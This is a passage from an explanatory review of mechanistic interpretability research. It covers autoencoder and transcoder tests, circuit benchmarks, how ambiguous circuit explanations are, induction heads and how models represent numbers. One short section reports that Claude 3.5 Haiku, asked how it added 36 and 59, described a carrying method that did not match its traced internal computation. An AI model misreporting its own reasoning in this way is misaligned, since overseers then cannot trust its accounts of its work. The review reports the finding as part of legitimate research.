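The design also allows a direct test of sparse autoencoders and transcoders. An MLP's output in this model is a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover such vectors from the output alone, while a transcoder learns to predict the output from the MLP's input. Korznikov and colleagues trained both on one layer, giving each the correct numbers of total and active features. For every true vector, they found the closest learned one. The average cosine similarity (1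 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder.

This is strong evidence against assuming that an autoencoder has found the network's own features because it reconstructs activations well. The autoencoder's assumptions were exactly true here, and it could have represented the right answer, but training produced a different one. The case for transcoders is weaker, because a score of 0.71 is far from perfect and a transcoder has almost the same form as the MLP it was copying. Changing how the transcoder selects active features did not remove its lead, but every version was still a single sparse layer.

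Researchers know the set of neurons in this model, but not the algorithm that combines them to continue a story. Korznikov and colleagues found small circuits for individual predictions. For example, 11 neurons were enough to recover 95% of the model's probability for "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". But they had to judge these circuits by faithfulness, as in any other language model.

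### A shared benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), makes faithfulness easier to compare by setting common tests on four language models, from GPT-2 Small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. The tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Researchers submit their results to a public leaderboard, which scores them on private test data.

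One track compares methods for finding circuits. Instead of judging a single circuit, it tests a series of them, which keep different shares of the network's edges. If $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the network with everything ablated, the faithfulness of a circuit $C_k$ that keeps a share $k$ of the edges is

$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

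Mueller and colleagues summarise the series in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher when the circuits do the task better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is lower when they behave more like the full model. If $f$ is 0.5 for half of the range and 1.5 for the rest, CPR is 1 because the deviations above and below 1 cancel out, but CMD is 0.5 because both add to the distance.

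The same choice can improve CPR and worsen CMD. Leaving out GPT-2 Small's negative heads, which lower the score of the correct name, can raise CPR while making the circuit less like the model. Some methods achieve a CPR above 3 on IOI, but the same series of circuits would have a CMD above 2, far worse than random circuits.

In the original comparison, a version of EAP-IG did best on average on both measures. Methods that select whole heads or MLPs did poorly, partly because selecting a head or MLP counts as including all its outgoing edges.

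The other track compares methods for locating a variable, scoring them mostly by IIA. For example, $17 + 25 = 42$ requires carrying a 1, while $30 + 47$ doesn't. If researchers have found where a model stores the carried digit, swapping in its value from the second problem should make the model answer 32 to the first. DAS generally led this track, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. For a city's continent in Llama-3.1, DAS averaged 75% IIA across layers, compared with 68% for selected neurons and 64% for autoencoder features.

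All the methods did worse on the carried digit. In Gemma 2 2B, DAS averaged 31% and neuron selection averaged 33%. This track doesn't provide the model's actual algorithm to check against, so a low score could mean either that the methods missed the variable or that the model doesn't add by carrying.

In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report the results of a later competition on the same benchmark and conclude that there is no clear winner. A method that averaged four sets of edge scores had the best CPR in several tests. On IOI in GPT-2 Small it scored 2.43, compared with 2.30 for the best earlier method, which patches every edge separately. Another team's method removed edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the training data. This method matched or beat the earlier ones on CMD in many tests, but it did worse on multiple-choice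 questions in Llama-3.1, where its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best earlier method.

Two extensions of DAS that use non-linear functions to locate variables raised the average IIA for continents in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 83% and 84%. Only one of them was tested on the carried digit, and it brought no improvement. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods might find variables the model doesn't contain, and ask for more controls. Networks with known circuits could help, but Gupta and colleagues assigned variables to whole heads and MLPs. A test of DAS would require networks that store variables in chosen directions, which they leave to future work.

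### From known circuits to unknown ones

The benchmark also includes a network trained to contain a known circuit for IOI, so we can check whether methods that do well on that network also do well on ordinary language models. In the table, higher AUROC and lower CMD are better. The "other prompt" methods take their replacement activations from a second prompt, as the benchmark's own tests do.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 Small (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 (CMD) |
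|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every edge separately, other prompt | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, other prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, other prompt | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG on activations, other prompt | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Results on the known circuit predict the other results poorly. Of the two versions of plain EAP, the one with averages did better on the known circuit, but its CMD in GPT-2 Small is about ten times higher. Patching every edge did worse than random on the known circuit but had the lowest CMD in GPT-2 Small. Results also differ somewhat between known circuits. Plain EAP did badly on Gupta and colleagues' 16 networks but about as well here as one version of EAP-IG.

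Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. AUROC tests whether a method found the right edges, while CMD tests whether the edges it found reproduce the behaviour, which several different sets of edges can do in a network with backup components. Measuring both on the same known circuit would help to show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures. Mueller and colleagues also used fewer examples when patching individual edges because that method is slow, which may have made its scores less reliable.

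But the measures can't be the whole explanation, because results also vary between ordinary models on the same task and measure. Patching every edge gave a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 Small and 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. One of the competition's new methods, which scores whole paths through the network, gave 0.02 and 0.57. None of the competition entries has a published score on the known circuit.

Lindner and colleagues recommend that a good method should work on a compiled network, but say that this isn't enough to validate it fully. Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that fail on their small networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. The results in the table suggest that researchers should investigate a failure before rejecting the method. Plain EAP may have failed on Gupta and colleagues' networks because of their tiny gradients, which an ordinary model might not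 have. The sparse autoencoder's failure in the story model is stronger evidence against the method, because that model satisfied the assumptions on which the method depends.

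## Can the evidence single out one explanation?

A network with a planted circuit has one intended explanation. Researchers who study ordinary trained networks tend to assume that these also have a single explanation, and write about finding "the" circuit for a task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to list huge numbers of possible explanations and check each one. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it. An explanation of a network is identifiable if no rival explanation passes the same tests.

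### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tried to explain it in the two ways that researchers use on larger networks. One is to find a circuit and then work out what it does. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it fits.

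For the first approach, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything else deleted, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". The 85 circuits had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

So many explanations fit partly because a neuron's activation can take more than two values. If a neuron holds $A+B$, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It can be read as "A or B" if anything above 0.5 counts as true, or as "A and B" if only values above 1.5 do. The choice of reading then affects which gates fit the neurons in the next layer.

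For the second approach, Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions to test two algorithms for XOR. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm's variables to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

### How two algorithms can pass the same test

It may seem odd that two different algorithms can both predict the result of every swap. A handmade network shows how this can happen. Here are two algorithms for XOR:

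$$\text{first: } (A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B), \qquad \text{second: } (A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A).$$

Suppose a network has four units

$$p = A+B, \quad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1), \quad r = \mathrm{ReLU}(A-B), \quad s = \mathrm{ReLU}(B-A),$$

and a fifth unit, $t$, which holds the right answer from a third copy of the calculation. The network answers "true" if

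$$y = (p-2q) + (r+s) - t$$

is above 0.5. On every input, both brackets and $t$ equal the right answer, so one of the brackets cancels $t$ and the other gives the output.

To test the first algorithm, let $p$ stand for "A or B" and $q$ for "A and B". If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0), swapping $p$ changes it from 0 to 1. This makes $y$ equal to 1, so the network answers "true", as the first algorithm predicts. To test the second algorithm, let $r$ stand for "A and not B" and $s$ for "B and not A". Swapping $r$ between the same two inputs also makes $y$ equal to 1, as the second algorithm predicts. Across all 16 pairs of inputs for each variable, both algorithms have an IIA of 100%.

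Neither algorithm fully describes the network. The first leaves out $r$, which implies that swapping $r$ should change nothing, but the swap we just made changed the answer. IIA doesn't detect this because it tests only the neurons that an explanation includes. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would also require a causal reason for leaving parts out. Such a test would reject both algorithms here. The right explanation is less tidy than either, because the network does the calculation three times.

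### How much the explanations disagree

The totals overstate how much the explanations differ. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. One second-layer neuron in that circuit has two inputs, "A and B are not both true" and "A and B are both false". In some interpretations the neuron is active when neither input is true, and in others it is active when the first input is false. These differ only when the first input is false and the second is true, which is impossible because A and B would have to be both true and both false. If interpretations that agree in every possible case are counted as one, the 24 become six.

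Interventions could also separate some of these interpretations. Researchers could set the two earlier neurons by hand to create the missing combination, then check which gate better matches the later neuron's response. Méloux and colleagues used only ordinary inputs at this step.

They also tried 56 formulas for XOR on this second network, and four fit it. All four work by ruling out the cases where both inputs are true or neither is. Two of the formulas differ only in where the "nots" go. The other two add a redundant check and also differ from each other only in where the "nots" go. So the search found only two substantially different algorithms, and they share the same main idea.

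But the remaining ambiguity is large, and it grows with the network. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, because a network that has to compute more functions has less spare capacity.

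Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers also had only three neurons each, so the result doesn't show how the problem changes in wide layers. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation can easily fit them all. Researchers can test a language model on far more inputs, but it also has far more parts to combine into rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

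### Any algorithm in any network

In those experiments, each variable had to match a group of neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines the opposite extreme, in which the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. The paper proves that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, with an IIA of 100%. The assumptions are:

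1. The possible inputs can be numbered, even if there are infinitely many. This is true of text.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give every variable its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
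5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The paper proves that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption is almost certain to hold for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in language models in which some tokens can never be the top prediction, but this seems rare in practice.

To see how the proof works, suppose we number the inputs. The map rewrites the activations for input 3 as (3, 3) and those for input 7 as (7, 7). Each coordinate alone identifies the input, so we can work out any variable's value from it.

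Suppose the base is input 3, the source is input 7, and the first coordinate belongs to the variable we want to swap. The swap produces (7, 3). No ordinary input produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it stands for. We work out what the algorithm would output if the variable came from input 7 and everything else came from input 3. Then we choose any unused activations that make the network produce that output. We never run out, because the set of activations that produce each output is a larger infinity than the set of combinations we need to match.

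The map therefore performs the computation that the algorithm is supposed to describe. It contains a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only turns the chosen activations into an output. The map can't correct the network's ordinary mistakes, though, because swapping an input with itself leaves the activations unchanged. This is why the proof needs the fifth assumption.

### Perfect scores in untrained networks

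The proof shows that such a map exists, but training might never find it. The researchers therefore trained reversible neural networks to act as maps. They first tested these on a task from earlier work on DAS, comparing two pairs of objects. With rotations, the algorithms that compute whether the objects in a pair are equal fitted the third layer much worse than the first two. With the more flexible maps, they fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so a finding about where the network stores a variable disappeared when the researchers changed the map.

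The most flexible maps also reached an IIA of over 80% in a network with random weights. But IIA for one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. When trained on only 1,000 examples, the map reached more than 99% on them. With 1.28 million examples, it did not exceed 55% even on the training data. The map was probably too small to hold the enormous table that the proof requires.

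For the IOI task, the proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving something away was named first or second. The researchers tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the IIA was 100% for untrained models with random weights at every size.

This goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that already give the right answers. Swapping between two different prompts usually produces a combination that the map does not have to match to any real prompt, so the map can learn to send it to activations that produce the right name. The IIA was lower in the two small models after full training, and the researchers suggest that late training may have made the information in their activations harder to reach.

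They then followed the largest model through training. It started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

| Map | How well the algorithm fitted |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer reversible network | Almost perfectly at every stage, including before training |
| Four-layer reversible network | Almost perfectly, except for a dip around step 1,000 |
| One or two layers | Perfectly, but only later in training |
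| Rotation | Almost perfectly only at the end, roughly following the model's accuracy |

Simpler maps became good enough as the model learned. This suggests that the complexity of the map is informative, because the map has less to do once the model has learned the task. But we don't know how much complexity to allow for a better score. Researchers argued over the same question about probes several years earlier and never settled it. They worried that a powerful probe could learn a property by itself.

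### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

The simplest response is to allow only rotations. The theorem doesn't apply to them, and the scores for rotations rose as the model improved. But this works only if the network represents the variable linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends deciding case by case whether there is good reason to expect that. It cites evidence that networks don't always do so, including a 2024 study of recurrent networks by Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger. Potts and Geiger helped develop DAS, so even researchers who favour causal abstraction have found variables that a rotation might miss.

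Restricting the map also doesn't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues matched variables directly to neurons, which is stricter than allowing rotations, and still found 159 alignments.

Another response is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training examples in relevant ways, since a table of answers is useless for inputs that aren't in it. When the researchers trained a map for the IOI task on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. The main experiments also used separate test examples, but these shared names with the training data, so they didn't reveal the problem.

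However, a bad explanation can also pass a test on new inputs. In the task with pairs of objects, the map's score of over 80% in a random network was also on examples it hadn't trained on. Failing on new names is good evidence that a map has memorised something, but passing a test on new inputs is weaker evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

### How many swaps are enough?

Researchers can rarely try every swap, so they usually estimate IIA from a random sample. If an alignment fails on a share $p$ of swaps, the chance that $n$ independent random swaps all succeed is

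$$(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1% and $n$ is 300, this chance is about 4.9%. So if an alignment chosen in advance passes 300 swaps in a row, we can be fairly confident that it fails on less than 1% of swaps of that kind.

Searching for an alignment weakens this guarantee. Suppose a search tries 1,000 false alignments, each of which fails on 1% of swaps. About 49 of them will pass all 300 swaps by luck. With 1,000 swaps per alignment, the expected number that pass by luck falls to about 0.04. Alternatively, researchers can choose an alignment first and then test it on new swaps.

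The calculation also assumes that the swaps are independent. A set of 20 prompts provides 380 ordered pairs of different prompts, but the pairs reuse the same few sentences, so 300 successes among them are much weaker evidence than 300 independent successes. The guarantee covers only the kinds of prompt that the researchers sampled. A larger sample can't distinguish between the two XOR algorithms in the handmade network, because each correctly predicts the result of every swap of its own variables.

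### Do we need only one explanation?

More than one of the rival explanations may be acceptable. Physicists can describe the motion of a planet with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics. The two start from different quantities but make the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of neural networks could sometimes coexist in this way. Two explanations at different levels of detail can also both be true, as with the two best-fitting algorithms for Alpaca's price check.

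This doesn't cover explanations that predict different results for some experiment. The two XOR algorithms, for instance, differ on whether swapping $r$ should matter, and someone who wants to switch off that unit safely needs to know which is right. Preferring the simpler explanation may not help. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

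Researchers can also judge explanations by whether they help predict and control the network. If two explanations lead to the same successful edits, someone who only needs those edits can use either. Wu and colleagues used a version of this argument to defend DAS against the criticism that it finds illusory subspaces, and Google DeepMind's preference for proxy tasks is based on a similar idea.

Joshi and colleagues reply that the problem returns when someone relies on the result outside the original test. For example, if every harmful request in a test set contains a swear word, a detector that does well might be detecting only the swearing, and would then miss a polite request for help with a poison. Success on a proxy task is therefore good evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that hold for the proxy task but not for the real goal.

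### Stating what the evidence leaves open

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the *equivalence class*, which is the set of explanations that the available experiments can't distinguish. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state the *estimand* and the *intervention class*. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question if it could be calculated perfectly, and the intervention class is the set of changes to the network that the claim is about.

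We can apply this to Wang and colleagues' claim that, in GPT-2 Small, the S-inhibition heads mainly signal to the name movers which position in the sentence not to attend to.

| Part of the claim | For the S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The average change in the logit difference between the two names |
| Intervention class | Replacing the four heads' outputs with their outputs on prompts with different names, a different order of names, or both |
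| Equivalence class | The heads carry the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name, or they carry whether that name came first or second |

The original experiments changed the order of the mentions and the distance between them at the same time. We could separate the two by adding "after a long lunch" just before the second "John", which increases the distance but keeps the order the same. We could then copy the heads' outputs from this prompt into the original one. If the heads carry only the order, the logit difference shouldn't change. If they carry the distance, the name movers should attend to the wrong place. An intermediate result would suggest that the heads carry some of both.

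The claim is about an average over prompts from a few templates, so it might not hold for a particular sentence or for other kinds of text. It also doesn't rule out that other parts of the network could do the same job.

How small the equivalence class needs to be depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose an invertible linear transformation mixes two features. According to Joshi and colleagues, this doesn't affect a simple classifier, which can learn different weights for the mixture. To steer a model towards a concept, researchers need to separate that concept's subspace from the others, but they may not need to separate the directions within it. To edit a single piece of knowledge, they need to isolate each feature.

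Better measurements of the same kind may not reduce the number of explanations that fit the evidence. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for speech and another for music. We could mix the two and adjust the decoder to undo the mixing, and the autoencoder would reconstruct its input equally well, so a low reconstruction error can't show that the features are really speech and music. Rewarding sparse features narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee a single answer. More varied data can also help. For example, pairs of texts that differ in sentiment but not in topic could make it possible to separate the two. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method Joshi and colleagues describe won't separate them.

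Researchers also need a rule for when two explanations count as the same, especially if they want to compare different networks. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the network's calculation unchanged, so its explanation shouldn't change either. The same is true if we double a ReLU neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weights. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2026 proposal by Barbiero and colleagues to define interpretability by the changes that should preserve an explanation's meaning. Two networks could then share an explanation if such changes turn one description into the other.

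Researchers still have to choose which changes to allow. If we allow only renumbering and rescaling, we might treat two networks as different when they store the same variables along rotated directions. If we allow every reversible function, then by the earlier theorem any algorithm fits any network that does the task. Joshi and colleagues also worry that favouring the changes people find natural might lead researchers to overlook structure that affects the network's behaviour but doesn't fit human concepts.

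## Do findings from small models hold in large ones?

To claim that a large network works like a small one, researchers need to know which differences to ignore. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the universality hypothesis as the idea that similar features and circuits occur across tasks and models. If it is true, they write, researchers may be able to transfer what they learn from toy models to the most advanced ones.

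Transfer from small models to large ones means different things for mechanisms, concepts and methods. A mechanism transfers if the large network produces the behaviour by the same steps. A concept can transfer even if the details don't. For example, the overlaps between token vectors in language models shrink with width much as the toy model of superposition predicts, though the toy model's pentagonal arrangements of features probably don't carry over. A method transfers if a tool developed on small networks also gives correct results on large ones.

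### Induction heads in small models

Induction heads are the best-known mechanism that researchers found in a toy language model and then looked for in larger ones. An induction head finds what followed the current token last time and predicts it again. It relies on an earlier head that marks each position with the token before it. This works for any tokens, so the head can continue a repeated string of random tokens even if that string never appeared in training.

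Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, count a head as an induction head if, on repeated random text, it attends to the token that followed the current token last time and raises that token's score. They chose a test of behaviour because they couldn't work out the mechanism from the weights of models with MLPs. Two heads can therefore pass the test but work differently. In GPT-2, for example, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. The induction head then attends to the position after that one.

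"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which it defined as predicting text better as more of it becomes available. It measured this by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed at the same time. A gap of 0.4 nats means that a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. One-layer models had no induction heads and never learned much from context.

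Two changes can happen together without one causing the other, so the researchers also changed the architecture. They let each attention head mix a position's key with the key before it:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $s$ between 0 and 1. A head can now see which token came before position $j$ without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads matter, a one-layer model with this change should learn much more from context, and it did. Deeper models with the change also improved earlier in training. Finally, removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

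In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how the heads form, using a minimal task and a modified two-layer transformer. They proved that training changes the weights along at most 19 directions, and found in experiments that only three of these account for the induction head. The time the head takes to form grows with the square of the context length.

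### Do induction heads explain few-shot learning?

The evidence from larger models was weaker. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, but didn't remove attention heads from the full-scale models. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so they couldn't tell precisely when the changes happened. Other kinds of head that combine information from several layers might have formed in the same period and contributed to in-context learning.

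Olsson and colleagues found suggestive examples in the largest model. One head that continued repeated random text also attended to the matching words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another helped with an invented labelling task, in which a month followed by an animal was "0", a colour followed by a fruit was "3", and so on. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples from the right category. They suggested that such heads attend to similar items as well as identical ones, but called the overall case for large models circumstantial.

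In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the idea by removing heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They focused on few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives examples of a task and then a new case. A prompt might list "hot: cold" and "tall: short" and end with "early:". The answer, "late", doesn't appear in the prompt, so a head that only copies earlier tokens can't supply it.

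Another kind of head, the function vector head, might help models learn from examples in a prompt. These heads produce a vector that represents the task, such as "give the opposite". Adding that vector to a model can make it do the task without useful examples. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average on prompts with the correct answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Earlier, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had found that some, but not all, of the most important heads for few-shot prompts in the model GPT-J were induction heads.

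Yin and Steinhardt selected the 2% of heads that scored highest as induction heads and the 2% that scored highest as function vector heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups. However, function vector heads tended to score higher on the induction test than about 90% of all heads. Removing induction heads could therefore damage few-shot learning by also removing some function vector heads.

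In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads was about as harmful as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did a lot of damage. The two kinds had similar effects in the smallest model, but the difference grew with model size, so someone studying only the smallest model could easily have missed it.

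This doesn't refute what Olsson and colleagues measured. When Yin and Steinhardt compared the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens instead, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. In their smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect on this measure than removing random heads. That is surprising, given the strong effects Olsson and colleagues found in small models, but the two studies used different models and removed different sets of heads.

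Large models do have induction heads, which help them use repeated text. But "in-context learning" meant different things in the two measurements, and it was a mistake to assume that an explanation of one would cover the other.

The heads' roles can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had earlier scored high on the induction test, but no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and score lower on induction because they now attend to other tokens too. Stopping induction heads from forming would help show whether function vector heads can form without them.

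### From clock arithmetic to ordinary addition

The transformer that learned to add modulo 113 represented numbers as points on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for similar structure in three models trained on general text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models added pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and got between 77% and 98% of the sums right.

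The models represented each number $a$ roughly as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles:

$$h_a = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\big]^T.$$

The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ gives the directions in the activations. The toy network's frequencies looked arbitrary, but these periods suit decimal numbers. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, for example, and the one with period 2 shows whether a number is odd or even.

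The sum 36 + 59 = 95 shows why a model would need several periods. If it scores each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(2\pi(95-c)/T)$, as the clock algorithm does, and all the circles count equally, the scores are:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
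| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The short periods easily rule out 96, but only the longest one separates 95 from 85. None of them can rule out 195, because it differs from 95 by 100, which is a multiple of every period. The model needs the straight line, or some other information about size, to rule it out. The toy network didn't have this problem because its answers started again from zero after 112.

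To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the fitted helix's approximation of a number's activation instead of the real activation. In GPT-J, this raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. Keeping only the nine directions in which the activations varied most uses as many numbers as the helix, but raised the logit by only 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just any ordering.

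They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark think that the MLPs combine the helices using trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate this step, which leaves an important gap in the explanation. Nanda and colleagues had the same difficulty with the toy network. Finding two input helices and a helix for the sum also doesn't rule out the pizza algorithm, which could produce the same result by a different calculation.

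The helix doesn't fully describe how the models represent numbers either. On integer division and multiplication by 1.5, it did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Nikankin and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2024, that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb instead of one algorithm.

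The toy work was useful because it gave researchers a reason to look for periodic structure in much larger models, and they found it. Nobody has yet shown that the whole mechanism transfers.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that people were using, answers particular prompts, including the same kind of sum. They found that it adds 36 and 59 along two main paths. One roughly estimates the size of the answer and leads to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other works out the last digit. On this path, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths point to 95.

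When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Its explanation didn't match the paths they had traced.

They traced the paths with an attribution graph, which shows how features affect one another and the output on one prompt. The graph describes a replacement model, not Claude itself. To make the replacement, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the MLPs. They kept the attention patterns from the original run and added uninterpretable "error nodes" to make up the difference between the two models' activations. They then removed the less important parts of the graph and grouped similar features by hand.

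The graph is therefore a hypothesis about Claude, and the researchers tested it by changing the corresponding activations in the original model. In one test, the prompt was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of a volume is its number plus 1959, and the same feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active. Replacing it with a feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the model's answer from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the feature, even outside ordinary arithmetic problems.

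Some successful interventions are less informative than others. The researchers hold the chosen features at fixed values up to a certain layer, so effects on other features before that layer always agree with the graph. They consider effects on the model's output the most important test. They also say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. We therefore can't infer from the published examples how Claude handles most prompts.

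This account and the helix may partly describe the same thing. In the helix, a circle with period 10 carries the last digit, and the straight line carries the rough size. A feature that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 could be built from such circles. The methods also influence what researchers find. Researchers who fit a helix are looking for waves, while a transcoder is trained to use few features at a time, which may favour separate lookup rules. Applying both methods to the same model would make it easier to tell whether a difference is real or comes from the methods.

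Even this evidence comes from a model that is now two years old, since Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024. Model size can also affect the results. Lindsey and colleagues compared which features were active on the same text in different languages, and found more overlap in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets. The smaller model would have given a poor estimate of how much Haiku shares between languages.

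### The smallest network that completes the name

Large models often reuse parts for several tasks, as Claude does with its addition feature. GPT-2 Small's induction heads also help it complete sentences about John and Mary. A network trained only to choose the right name wouldn't already have these heads, so it might learn a different method.

Adhikari tested this with an attention-only network and a very simple version of the task. Each prompt contains two names, one of them repeated, such as "John Mary John", and the answer is the name that appears once. With one layer and one head, the network gave each name about a 50% chance, but with two heads it was always right.

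According to Adhikari, the first head adds the vectors for both names, and the second adds the difference between the right name and the wrong one. If $r$ and $w$ stand for these vectors, the total is roughly

$$(r+w) + (r-w) = 2r,$$

so the wrong name cancels out.

GPT-2 Small uses a different method. Its earlier heads detect the repeated name, and its name mover heads then attend to the other name. The one-layer network can't do this, because the attention score from its final position to a name depends only on that name and where it is. If the prompt starts with "John Mary", each head's relative attention to these two names is the same whichever name comes third.

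This raises a problem for part of Adhikari's explanation. He says, based on attention patterns averaged over many prompts, that the second head attends to the unrepeated name. The averages may show such a pattern, but the head can't produce it by detecting the repetition. The network has to use the third name in another way, for instance by subtracting it from the other two.

The test was also easy. With only six names, there are 60 possible prompts, and every training batch contained all of them, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the network could handle a new name. The names also always appear in the same positions, while GPT-2 Small has to process sentences of different lengths.

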